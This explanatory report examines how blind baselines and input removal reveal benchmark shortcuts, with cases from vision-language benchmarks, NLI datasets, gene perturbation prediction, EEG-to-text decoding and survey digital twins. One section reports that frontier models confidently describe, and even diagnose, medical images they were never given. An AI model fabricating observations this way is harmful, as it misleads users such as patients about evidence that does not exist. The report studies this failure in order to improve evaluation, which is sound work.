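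Developers can exploit such patterns without seeing the test set, because new questions from the same templates contain them too. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 such questions. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it. Anyone who saw only the 20.4-point gain would probably conclude that the model had become much better at spatial reasoning.

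It matters that the blind score is measured without images at test time as well as in training. Ye and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on visual questions. Training without the images still produced a gain of 0.137, compared with 0.238 with them, but only when the model received images at test time. Without images at test time, no version gained more than 0.05, so the model had learned something from text that it needed images to apply.

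### Repairing a benchmark

Per-question scores make it possible to repair a benchmark by deleting the questions that a blind model can answer. Brown and colleagues did this for VSI-Bench with hand-written filters for each question type, which removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. The filters removed, for example, questions about objects whose size was close to the average for their category. The blind score of the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7.

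Deleting the questions that are easiest to guess inevitably lowers the blind score somewhat, so the gap between the two scores is more informative. It widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas deleting the same share of questions at random left it at 12.4. An automatic version removes the questions with the highest bias scores in batches and retrains the competitor after each batch. When it removed as many questions of each type as the filters had, the gap reached 14.5 to 14.7 points. The benefit also depends on the model, and the gap barely changed for models whose blind scores were already low.

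Deleting examples can also introduce a new shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of removing every contradiction that contains the word "no", which then occurs mostly in the other two classes and becomes a clue to them. Similarly, if objects of typical size are removed from VSI-Bench, a competitor could learn to avoid typical sizes. The model that scored 32.0 had no opportunity to learn this, because it had trained on questions from the original templates. Brown and colleagues recommend repeating the cross-validation on the repaired set before any release, but they did not do so themselves. Until that is done, 32.0 is a rather weak lower estimate of what a competitor could score.

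There is no single correct list of questions to delete. Brown and colleagues also built a competitor from a random forest, a simpler statistical method, with hand-chosen features. Only 68 of the 200 questions selected with the language model were among the 1,000 selected with the forest, although the two methods used somewhat different ranking scores. The hand-written filters also changed what the benchmark covers, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones.

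### Questions written from the image alone

Designers can try to prevent shortcuts when they write the questions. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* took 540 images from existing benchmarks and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write four new questions about each. For three of the questions, Gemini also received the original question or simpler questions about the image. For the fourth, it received only the image, so that it couldn't inherit the wording of an existing question. Six open models without the image scored between about 1% and 9% across all the new questions, and 2.2% to 3.9% on those written from the image alone.

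The same models scored only 5.2% to 8.7% on the *original* questions without the image, so the new way of writing questions can't explain most of the low scores. A likelier reason is that the models had to answer in their own words, with no list of options to guess from. The same format may explain why GPT-6 Astra scores only 6.6% without the media on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, against 53.6% with them. Its successes without the media were largely lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers. It passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only four in all three.

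Questions written from the image alone were also lower in quality. Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of their reference answers, compared with 12% to 22% for the other three kinds. No one trained a competitor on these questions. The models answered them without that training, and this kind of test failed to distinguish VSI-Bench from MMStar.

### Shortcuts that a blind competitor cannot find

Feng and colleagues argue that a blind competitor's failure doesn't show that a dataset is free of flaws, and they built two artificial datasets to demonstrate this. For the first, they made three copies of every SNLI item, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A model given only the hypothesis can't do better than chance, because each hypothesis appears equally often with all three labels. A model that is also given the premise can score 100% without any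 inference, because the premise names the label.

A competitor that sees only the premise would catch this, so the second dataset hides the label in both parts. Each premise contains one of the code words A, C and E, and each hypothesis one of B, D and F. The combination determines the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
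| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. If the items consist only of these nine combinations, either code word alone provides no information about the label, but the two together determine it. Both blind competitors therefore stay at chance, even though a lookup table solves the dataset.

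Real datasets are less extreme. On SNLI, Feng and colleagues' competitor scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone. Adding one word, the last noun of the premise, raised its score to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items it had missed. The full model scored 88.3%. In one example, the hypothesis is that a boy is crying, and the added word is "camera". With that word, the competitor correctly answers "contradiction", apparently because people near cameras in the training data tend to smile.

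This may not all be a shortcut. In their other example, the word "train" helps the model conclude that a boy is playing with toys, and the word is at least weak evidence about the scene. Gururangan and colleagues found a clearer case in SNLI, where 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A model could use this overlap without understanding either sentence, and a competitor given only one of them can't detect it.

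The objection is correct. A low blind score shows only that this learner found little in the part of the item it received. For example, a competitor that doesn't receive an X-ray can't detect a hospital's metal token on it. Evaluators can add competitors that receive other parts of the input, or fragments of it as Feng and colleagues did, but they can't list every possible shortcut in advance. Brown and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their own method.

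### Full models that use the context anyway

The opposite objection is that a blind competitor can do well on a dataset even when full models trained on it use the context. Srikanth and Rudinger tested this with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, which scored 70% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 91% with the premise. The 21-point gain suggests that the premise mattered. They also edited the context of some items so that the correct answer changed. These items are a harder test, because a model that ignores the context will keep its old answer and get them wrong.

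RoBERTa averaged 73% on the 300 edited SNLI items, 18 points below its ordinary score. A simple word-counting model, which also saw the full input, got only 16%, so the edits had not just added new giveaway words. RoBERTa's much higher score is therefore good evidence that it used the premise. It scored only 42% on items edited from neutral to entailment. Workers had added purposes and details to neutral hypotheses, and RoBERTa may have kept treating such sentences as neutral even after the premise had come to support them. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that clues in the data sometimes override the context.

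The blind score does not show how often this happens. Elazar and colleagues compared blind scores across datasets with the results of their replacement test on full models. On MultiNLI, blind competitors beat the most common answer by 20 to 30 points, and full models changed between 47% and 82% of the answers tested. On three reading-comprehension datasets the blind advantage was larger, 32 to 71 points, yet full models changed more than 95% of their answers, so a high blind score did not settle how full models would behave. Some of those blind reading scores are surprisingly high, given that Kaushik and Lipton had found the original SQuAD hard to solve from the question alone. Where the blind advantage was below 10 points, nearly all the models responded to the replacement, so a low blind score was a fairly good sign in these experiments.

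## One prediction for every case in biology, brain decoding and simulated people

Many tasks require a model to produce thousands of measurements, a sentence or a rating on a scale, rather than choose from a short list of answers. In these tasks, the equivalent of always answering yes is making the same prediction for every case, such as the average of the training data. When researchers added this baseline to published comparisons, it often did as well as much more elaborate models.

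### Predicting what happens when a gene is switched on or off

Biologists can use CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to switch a chosen gene on or off in living cells, an intervention called a perturbation. They then count the RNA molecules in each cell to see how active its other genes are. There are too many genes, and far too many combinations of genes, to test them all, so researchers train models on the perturbations they have measured to predict the effects of the rest.

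The instance input here is the identity of the perturbed gene. The answer is the average activity of each measured gene after the perturbation. The simplest baseline is the *training mean*, which averages the results of all perturbations in the training data and predicts that average for every new gene.

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested models on perturbations of single genes that were absent from their training data. Several were foundation models, pretrained on data from millions of cells. On three datasets, no deep learning model consistently beat predicting the training mean. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also found that a simple baseline beat the best deep models.

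A simple linear model that used perturbation measurements from another cell type consistently beat all the others, so the identity of the perturbed gene does carry usable information. The problem went unnoticed in earlier publications partly because of weak baselines. For example, the linear model in the original evaluation of scGPT, one of the foundation models, apparently predicted no change for any unseen perturbation.

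Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested the models' predictions for two genes activated at once. Every model had a substantially larger error than a rule that adds up the separate effects of the two genes. This rule needs to know which genes were activated, so it is not blind, but the models had failed to exploit the same information in their own training data. For most of the measured genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT did not vary from one perturbation to another, and those of GEARS and scFoundation varied much less than the real responses. This is the most direct evidence in the study that the models made little use of the input, because it doesn't depend on the scoring method.

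### Why the average scores so well

The easiest score to do well on is the correlation, across genes, between predicted and measured activity. *The Delta Gap* (Gao, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.977 on 509 unseen perturbations for GEARS, a neural network that uses known relationships between genes. But a typical perturbation changes only tens to hundreds of genes out of thousands, so a list of normal activity levels correlates strongly with the result of almost any perturbation.

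Gao therefore subtracted the activity of unperturbed cells from both the prediction and the measurement, and correlated the changes. GEARS's correlation fell to 0.076, while predicting each gene's average change in the training data scored 0.267. Retraining GEARS to match the changes, with further corrections, raised its score only to 0.218, although the retrained network predicted more accurately whether each gene's activity would go up or down (68% correct, against 57% for the fixed prediction).

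Correlating changes is still an imperfect test, because different perturbations share some effects. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) found that 46% of perturbed cells in the RPE1 cell line were in the first phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of unperturbed ones. This happened because many perturbations damage the chromosomes, and RPE1 cells respond by ceasing to divide. Experimenters can also create a shared effect by choosing genes from the same biological process.

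Write the change caused by perturbation $p$ as

$$\Delta_p = s + d_p,$$

where $s$ is the shift that all perturbations share and $d_p$ is specific to this one. The training mean predicts roughly $s$ every time. If the two parts are uncorrelated across genes, its correlation with the true change is the square root of the share of the variance that belongs to $s$, as with question averages in a survey.

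Viñas Torné and colleagues compared the training mean with scGPT, GEARS and CPA on ten datasets. For unseen single genes, the training mean had the highest correlation on all ten. They also measured how closely the individual changes in each dataset pointed in the direction of the average change. Across datasets, this measure correlated at 0.91 with scGPT's score and at 0.95 with that of GEARS, so the similarity of a dataset's perturbations to one another predicted quite accurately how well either model would do on it.

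Their correction is to measure changes from the average *perturbed* cell instead of the average unperturbed cell. This removes $s$ from both the predicted and measured changes, leaving only $d_p$ to predict. The training mean then predicts almost no change. On unseen single genes, every method's score fell to a low level, though scGPT did slightly better than the rest.

A second measure, *centroid accuracy*, checks whether a predicted profile is closer to the true profile of its own perturbation than to those of other perturbations. On average, the models barely exceeded the training mean. scGPT was the best overall and did particularly well for genes involved in making proteins. It could also partly separate perturbations that destabilise the chromosomes from those that don't, with an area under the curve of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So scGPT uses the identity of the perturbed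 gene to some extent. This is compatible with the flat predictions that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found for most genes, since a few responsive genes would be enough to produce these results.

Even with the new reference, the corrected correlation doesn't measure how strong an effect is, depends on which perturbations go into the average, and works poorly when a perturbation has very little effect.

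### The dispute over whether deep models beat the average

*Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) argues that the training mean does well because of the metrics, and attributes this to signal dilution as well as the shared shift. Ordinary squared error counts every gene equally, so getting the few responsive genes wrong adds little to a model's error.

In 10,000 simulated datasets, the training mean's correlation with the true changes was higher when the unperturbed cells differed systematically from all the others, and also when there were fewer unperturbed cells. The number of unperturbed cells matters because their average is subtracted from both the prediction and the measurement. With fewer cells, that average is noisier, and the shared noise makes the prediction and the measurement look more alike.

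Mejia and colleagues propose a score that gives more weight to the genes that distinguish a perturbation from the others:

$$R^2_w = 1 - \frac{E}{V}, \qquad E = \sum_j w_j\,(c_j - \hat c_j)^2, \qquad V = \sum_j w_j\,(c_j - m)^2.$$

Here $c_j$ and $\hat c_j$ are the true and predicted changes of gene $j$ from the average perturbed cell, the weights $w_j$ add up to one, and $m$ is the weighted average of the true changes. A prediction equal to the average perturbed cell has $\hat c_j = 0$ for every gene. Its error $E$ then exceeds the variance $V$ by $m^2$, so its score is never above zero. The upper reference uses half of the cells that received a perturbation to predict the other half, which shows how well a repeat of the experiment would do. On these metrics the training mean scores at the bottom of the scale, while informative predictors score higher. Training GEARS with weighted errors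 also improved its predictions.

The same group followed this with a 2025 preprint by Miller, Mejia and others that has its conclusion as the title, *Deep learning-based genetic perturbation models do outperform uninformative baselines on well-calibrated metrics*.

This claim and the earlier negative results can both be true. A prediction can contain real information about the perturbed gene and still have a larger error than the average, if it also contains a lot of noise. Huang and colleagues demonstrated this with real cells. They divided the cells that had received each perturbation into separate groups, so that one group could serve as a repeat of the experiment for another. They then predicted one group's response with a mixture, a proportion $a$ of the repeat and $1-a$ of the average over all perturbations. If the noise in the two groups is independent, the expected squared error is

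$$(1-a)^2\lVert s_t\rVert^2 + a^2 V_q + V_y,$$

where $s_t$ is now the part of the response specific to perturbation $t$, $V_q$ is the noise in the repeat and $V_y$ the noise in the response being predicted. The average alone ($a=0$) pays for missing the specific part, and the repeat alone ($a=1$) pays for its noise.

The error was lowest at $a = 0.2$, a mix of four parts average to one part repeat. Because the curve is quadratic, a minimum there means that the pure repeat, an actual measurement of the right perturbation, had a larger error than the pure average, which ignores which gene was perturbed. Meanwhile, the correlation across genes kept rising up to the pure repeat. So a larger squared error than the average's, the kind of error that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues mainly used, doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing about individual genes. This objection doesn't apply to their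 finding that many predictions did not vary.

Some metrics can't detect whether a model has learned gene-specific effects. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the responses among the gene labels, two popular measures of the distance between distributions did not change, so a model could score perfectly on both while assigning every effect to the wrong gene.

The paper's own gain over the training mean was a modest 2.31 percentage points, which means it predicted the direction of change correctly for about two more of the 100 most responsive genes. The gain came from RPE1 cells. In a subset of the experiments, it grew with the amount of training data, from nothing at 10% of the perturbations to 2.38 points at 100%. There was no detectable gain in K562, a leukaemia cell line, and the result on a third dataset was inconclusive. The gain came from a fairly simple statistical method, kernel ridge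 regression on descriptions of the proteins. The one neural network tried was never distinguishable from the training mean, but scGPT and GEARS were not tested, so the main dispute remains open.

By late 2026 the two sides had not agreed on a common measure. According to Huang and colleagues, two large comparisons published that year, including *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, both found that different metrics pick up different biological signals. In their 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues still find that foundation models often fail to beat simpler approaches. There is good evidence for some gene-specific prediction, at least for scGPT and for certain groups of genes, but only weak evidence that deep models predict unseen perturbations much better than a simple average.

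### Text from brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Several groups have trained models to reconstruct the text a person is reading from their EEG, hoping eventually to help people who can't speak. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) re-examined one such system, which converts the recording into input for BART, a pretrained language model that then writes the text.

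The system was trained on real EEG or on random numbers, and tested on either. The scores below are BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of generated words that occur in the correct text.

| Trained on | Tested on | Given the correct previous words | Writing on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.34 | 13.87 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.69 | 14.22 |

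The original evaluation had used *teacher forcing*, which means the model received the correct previous words before it chose each new one, regardless of what it had written so far. This is normal in training, but in a test it gives the model most of the answer. BART can often guess the next word from the previous ones, with or without a brain recording. For one film review, the system trained on EEG and the one trained on noise produced the same garbled sentence, including the same correct words. A patient who wanted to communicate could not supply the correct previous words, because the system is supposed to decode them.

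Without teacher forcing, the scores fell by about two thirds and the EEG still made no difference. The outputs often began with "He was" regardless of what the person had been reading, which is close to a constant prediction for free text.

The last row is a blind competitor, whereas the second shows what a system trained on EEG could do without it.

Another language model, T5, is a possible exception. After training on EEG, it scored about one point higher on EEG than on noise when writing on its own. In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between T5 trained and tested on EEG (16.59) and T5 trained and tested on noise (15.50). They tested eight models on the same reading data, ZuCo, and report that none of the differences between EEG and noise was statistically significant.

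Zhang and colleagues think the data are part of the problem, because a person's EEG for the same sentence changes a lot from day to day. They recorded a new dataset, COFETT, in which participants silently recalled the same sentences over several days. They also changed the task so that the model converts the EEG into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, instead of writing text. The score is the correlation between this embedding and that of the correct sentence. The BART system scored 0.149 with EEG and 0.060 with noise, and the other seven models showed similar gaps.

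This would be good evidence that the models use the recordings, but the noise control is doubtful. All eight noise scores for COFETT match those for ZuCo to the last digit, although the two datasets contain different sentences, so the noise models may never have been run on the new data. The control matters because the participants repeated their sentences, and the training and test recordings came from different sessions of the same person. A model trained on noise could learn the average embedding of those sentences and output it every time, which might well give a correlation above 0.060 with the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues also found that, for the same person at the same time, recordings of the same sentence were only slightly more alike than recordings of different sentences, so any signal is probably weak.

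### Digital twins of survey respondents

In survey research, a *digital twin* is a language model that is given information about a particular person and answers questions on that person's behalf. Companies already sell such twins as a substitute for human respondents. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested them in 19 preregistered studies. In these studies, 1,784 people answered new questions on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and misinformation. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions for each person, using that person's earlier answers to more than 500 other questions. The researchers then repeated the test with less information given to the model.

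| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive when compared with the other results in the column. Adding hundreds of a person's answers raised accuracy by 0.014 for a model given no information about the person, and by only 0.002 (not statistically significant) for a model already given the person's age, sex, income and similar details.

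Much of this is due to the metric. Accuracy here is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. If the true answers are spread evenly along a continuous scale, they are on average a quarter of the scale away from the midpoint, so always answering with the midpoint scores 0.75. On a seven-point scale with equally common answers, it scores 0.71. The best constant answer is the median human answer, which scores at least as high as the midpoint and much higher when most people agree.

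Earlier studies reported higher figures partly because they divided a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency when asked the same question twice. In one study, this raised accuracy from 72% to 88%. This is a reasonable way to allow for people who change their minds, but it raises the score of a fixed prediction by the same factor, so one that was 70% accurate would score 86%.

### Correlation across people and across questions

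Peng and colleagues calculated each correlation across people, one question at a time. They report that an earlier study of more than 1,000 twins built from two-hour interviews found a much higher correlation, but calculated it across questions, one person at a time. The same predictions can score well under one calculation and poorly under the other. Suppose three people rate three products from 1 to 7, and the model predicts the average rating of each product for everybody.

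| | Product 1 | Product 2 | Product 3 | Correlation across products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for everyone | 6 | 4 | 2 | |
| Ana | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0.99 |
| Ben | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Carla | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.87 |

The predictions in each row seem to fit that person well only because most people prefer the first product to the third. Within each column, the prediction is the same for all three people, so it can't show who likes a product more than the others do.

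A correlation across questions may be useful to someone who only wants to know which of several products a customer is likely to prefer, since popular products are often a good guess. Someone who wants to know which customers will buy a product, or which voters will support a candidate, needs the correlation across people.

The twins do use some of the personal information, as measured by correlation across people. The correlation rose from 0.145 with demographics to 0.197 with the full record, and setting the model to answer less randomly gave 0.232. Without personal data it was still 0.080, because some participants saw different versions of a question and the model responded to the wording.

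When the outcome was how strongly people felt a lack of control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with an example of two people who rate themselves 2 and 4. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both, and twins based on the full record might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the twins based on the full record put the two people in the right order.

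Still, the personal record did not change the answers much. Twins with the full record gave answers closer to those of the model with no personal data (an average distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the people they were imitating (0.252). Their answers varied less than the human ones for 154 of the 164 outcomes. A correlation of about 0.2 is weak by most standards, and newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve on the best GPT-4.1 result.

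### Personality from a person's own writing

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked them to complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. They scored the answers on five traits, each from 1 to 5, and compared the results with the person's actual scores. They then asked the same models to complete the questionnaire without any posts.

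For openness to experience, GPT-4 was off by 0.50 on average and Gemma, a much smaller model, by 0.49. The main baseline, a random score drawn from the distribution in a large population, was off by 0.68. Gemma did slightly better without the posts, at 0.47, than with them.

The random draws were also a weak baseline. If people's scores follow a normal distribution, the average error of a random draw from that distribution is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of always predicting the mean. If the 125 users had matched the population, always predicting its mean would have cut the error from 0.68 to about 0.48.

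Di Cursi and colleagues then found that GPT-4's error on openness was about 1.1 for the quarter of people with the lowest scores, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the highest quarter. A model that gave nearly everyone a high score would produce this pattern. Most users were quite open, with a median score of 4.25, so the average error hid how badly the model did on less open people.

The posts sometimes helped. When Llama answered the whole questionnaire at once, its error on agreeableness fell from 1.33 without the posts to 0.68 with them. However, 1.33 is a very large error to start from, and text from any ordinary person might have moved Llama's default answers closer to the average. A few cases are more convincing, such as GPT-4 on agreeableness, where the posts seemed to help in more than one part of the range.

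Even when the three smaller models received the person's actual trait scores, they tended towards average answers for people at one or both ends of the range, so reading personality from posts was not the only difficulty. GPT-4 could turn the scores into suitable answers across the whole range for extraversion and neuroticism. All four models are old as of late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

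### Differences between groups

Researchers also use language models to simulate populations by prompting them with a description of a type of respondent, such as a married, employed woman of a certain age and education in Mexico. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, against the World Values Survey. It compared the predicted and real distributions of answers for up to 687 such groups on four questions about happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust.

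The fixed baseline predicted the same distribution for every group, the average over all groups. It was at least as accurate as the models in 157 of 164 combinations of model version, question and method of obtaining the answer. The baseline had an advantage because its average came from the same survey answers used to score the predictions. A model could score worse than the baseline by misjudging the overall average, even if it predicted the differences between groups exactly.

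Another of their measures rules that out. It is the rank correlation between two sets of distances, those between each pair of groups in the survey and those between the same pairs in the model's answers. A model that is wrong about the average but right about which groups resemble each other would still score well. The median correlation was 0.060, while the median accuracy was 0.832.

These models' answers changed with the description of the group, as a grounded model's should, but not in the right way. Most results from the unmodified models showed too little variation between groups, but nine of 52 showed more than the survey did. The correlation exceeded 0.1 in only one of those nine.

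Fine-tuning on other survey questions did not solve the problem. After the models were trained on Mexican answers, their average responses moved closer to the Mexican average, but a score combining accuracy with the amount and pattern of variation among Mexican groups fell slightly, by 0.010.

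## Removing the input from the model under test

A blind competitor shows how much of a benchmark some rule could solve without the input, but the model under test may never have learned that rule. To find out how well this model does without the input, an evaluator asks it the same questions with and without the inputs and compares the scores. Unlike Asadi and colleagues, who trained their super-guesser on the benchmark's questions, the evaluator does not train the model on them first.

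An evaluator can remove an image with or without telling the model, or replace it with a blank picture or random noise. The choice affects the result. Ye and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, on 601 geometry problems. It got 17.5% right with the diagrams, 9.0% with grey rectangles (51% of its original accuracy) and 6.8% with no image (39%). A blank picture is also still an input, so a model that answers that a grey rectangle contains no dog has used its input correctly.

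### Four frontier models without their images

Asadi and colleagues ran the best-known removal experiment on GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, all leading models in 2025. They used three medical benchmarks (VQA-RAD on radiology, MicroVQA on microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM on general medicine) and three others on academic subjects and videos (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME). They removed the images but left the prompts unchanged, so the models still received instructions to answer "based on the microscopy image". They measured the *mirage score*, which is the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them.

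The models' average mirage scores were between 70% and 80%. Benchmark averages ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images on the two benchmarks where the researchers tried it. They suspect models had learned the patterns of these public benchmarks, or some of the test items, during training.

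They also report that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the amount the images added, so every mirage score was above 50%. Their counts for a later experiment don't quite fit this, since Gemini-3-Pro answered 335 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions (32%) correctly without images and 69% with them, a mirage score of 47%. These counts may come from a separate run. The counts cover three models on three benchmarks, and the average mirage score over the nine combinations is 63%, which is still high but below the headline range.

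### Invented images

The models often described the missing images. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about pictures that they did not supply, and counted a response as a *mirage* if it neither said that the picture was missing nor expressed uncertainty. GPT-5 judged the responses. The models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average, and most did so 90% to 100% of the time after the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas licence plate and a crowd of exactly 98 people. When asked which tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

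Gemini-3-Pro also diagnosed five kinds of non-existent medical images, 200 times each. It reported diseases much more often than normal findings, and heart attacks and melanoma were among its most frequent diagnoses. The prompt stated that one image was attached, so this experiment resembles a failed upload more than a user forgetting to attach the file. The models noticed the missing image more often in their ordinary chat interfaces, but mostly did not when the prompt mentioned an attachment.

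A model that describes an X-ray it was never given may still read a real one correctly. But since a model can write a detailed description without an image, such a description is poor evidence that it used the image.

### Telling the model to guess

To find questions that don't need the image, evaluators often tell the model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing it without comment, using GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks. The instruction to guess lowered accuracy on all three. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher without the instruction in 23 of 30 subjects, lower in five and the same in two.

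They hypothesize that a model draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it assumes an image is present, but relies on more obvious clues when told to guess. They tested only one model, and the added instruction also told it to write down its reason, so the two conditions differed in more than whether the model was told to guess. It is more certain that a test that uses only the instruction to guess can underestimate what a model can do without the input. For other models, leaving out that instruction could cause the underestimate. Gemma-4-26B declined every question about the presence of a finding in the chest X-ray audit, and would probably have scored higher if the testers had told it to guess.

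### Correcting for chance

The mirage score includes lucky guesses. VQA-RAD consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scores 70% with the images and 50% by guessing without them would have a mirage score of 71%.

Ye and colleagues therefore subtract the chance level $c$ from both accuracies:

$$\rho = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{sighted}} - c}.$$

For multiple-choice questions, $c$ is one divided by the number of options, averaged over the questions. The formula for $\rho$ follows from assuming that a model answers a share $k$ of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then $a = k + (1-k)c$, which gives $k = (a-c)/(1-c)$. Dividing $k$ without images by $k$ with images cancels $1-c$ and leaves $\rho$.

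The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on multiple-choice questions.

| Benchmark | With images | Without images | Chance | Raw ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 49.3% | 40.9% | 37.7% | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse | 46.5% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MMMU | 50.6% | 41.3% | 26.3% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMVP | 66.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| MMStar | 55.4% | 26.1% | 26.9% | 0.47 | −0.03 |

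The raw ratios for BLINK and MathVerse are nearly equal, but random guessing accounts for most of the accuracy that remained without images on BLINK and all of it on MMVP.

Corrected ratios are less precise than they look. On BLINK, the model was only about 12 points above chance with the images, so the 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.45 even with 1,901 questions. When a model barely beats chance with the images, the ratio becomes meaningless. InternVL3-9B was less than three points above chance on one set of questions, and its corrected ratio was −2.4, with an interval from −18 to 6.5. The ratio also depends on using the right chance level, $c$. For HallusionBench, which has yes-or-no questions, the ratio is 0.79 if $c$ is zero and −0.26 if $c$ is 50%.

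The same correction lowers the average for the nine combinations of model and benchmark in the mirage experiments from 63% to 47%, using five options per question for the two medical benchmarks and four for MMMU-Pro. So luck explains part of the original result, but these models still kept nearly half of their above-chance accuracy without seeing any images.

Newer results on other questions are much less alarming. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 960 questions from ten sets of visual questions. It reduced every question to the correct answer and one wrong one, so chance was 50%. The models scored between 57% and 94% with the images and between 49% and 60% without them. The best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, fell from 93.5% to 55.2%, a raw ratio of 0.59 and a corrected ratio of 0.12.

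SigLIP, a simpler kind of model that picks the option whose text best matches the image, fell from 59.5% to 49.4% when it received a grey picture. Chance is 50%, so SigLIP did only a little better than guessing with the image and no better without it. Its raw ratio was still 0.83, which makes it seem to need the image much less than Gemini does.

The difference from the mirage experiments is probably due more to the questions than to better models. GPT-4.1, which is older than GPT-5.1, had a corrected ratio of only 0.26 in the tests by Kang and colleagues.

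### Default answers

Subtracting chance assumes that a model without the input guesses at random, but many models give one default answer instead, so their score depends on how often that answer is correct. On the 3D benchmark described earlier, default answers scored 51% on a yes-or-no task, where subtracting chance would rightly leave almost nothing. They scored 43% on a task that asked for a number and offered no options. With the usual correction, chance on that task would be zero, and the whole 43% would be treated as knowledge.

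Default answers can also make two similar models look very different. Another task on that benchmark was to judge whether an object made of blocks has a column above a given height. With the images, Qwen3.5-27B scored 89.6% and Gemma4-31B scored 83%. Without them, Qwen always gave the more common answer and scored 77%, while Gemma always gave the rarer one and scored 23%. Gemma lost 60 points and Qwen lost 13 largely because they repeated different answers, so the gap is not evidence that Gemma relies on images far more.

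Removing the images can even raise a score. In a multiple-choice version of a block-counting task, the designers deliberately made the third option correct every time. Gemma scored 78% with the images. Without them, it always chose the third option and scored 100%.

### Deleting the questions that models can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues also use removal to filter benchmarks. Their method, B-Clean, has three main steps:

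1. Run every model in the comparison without images.
2. Delete every question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. Compare the models, with images, on the questions that remain.

The filter also has an optional step, not used here, that deletes questions a specially trained text-only model can answer. The table gives each model's accuracy with images before and after filtering.

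| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

The MicroVQA result looks devastating. B-Clean removed 77% of the questions, and GPT-5.1 then did worse than random guessing among five options.

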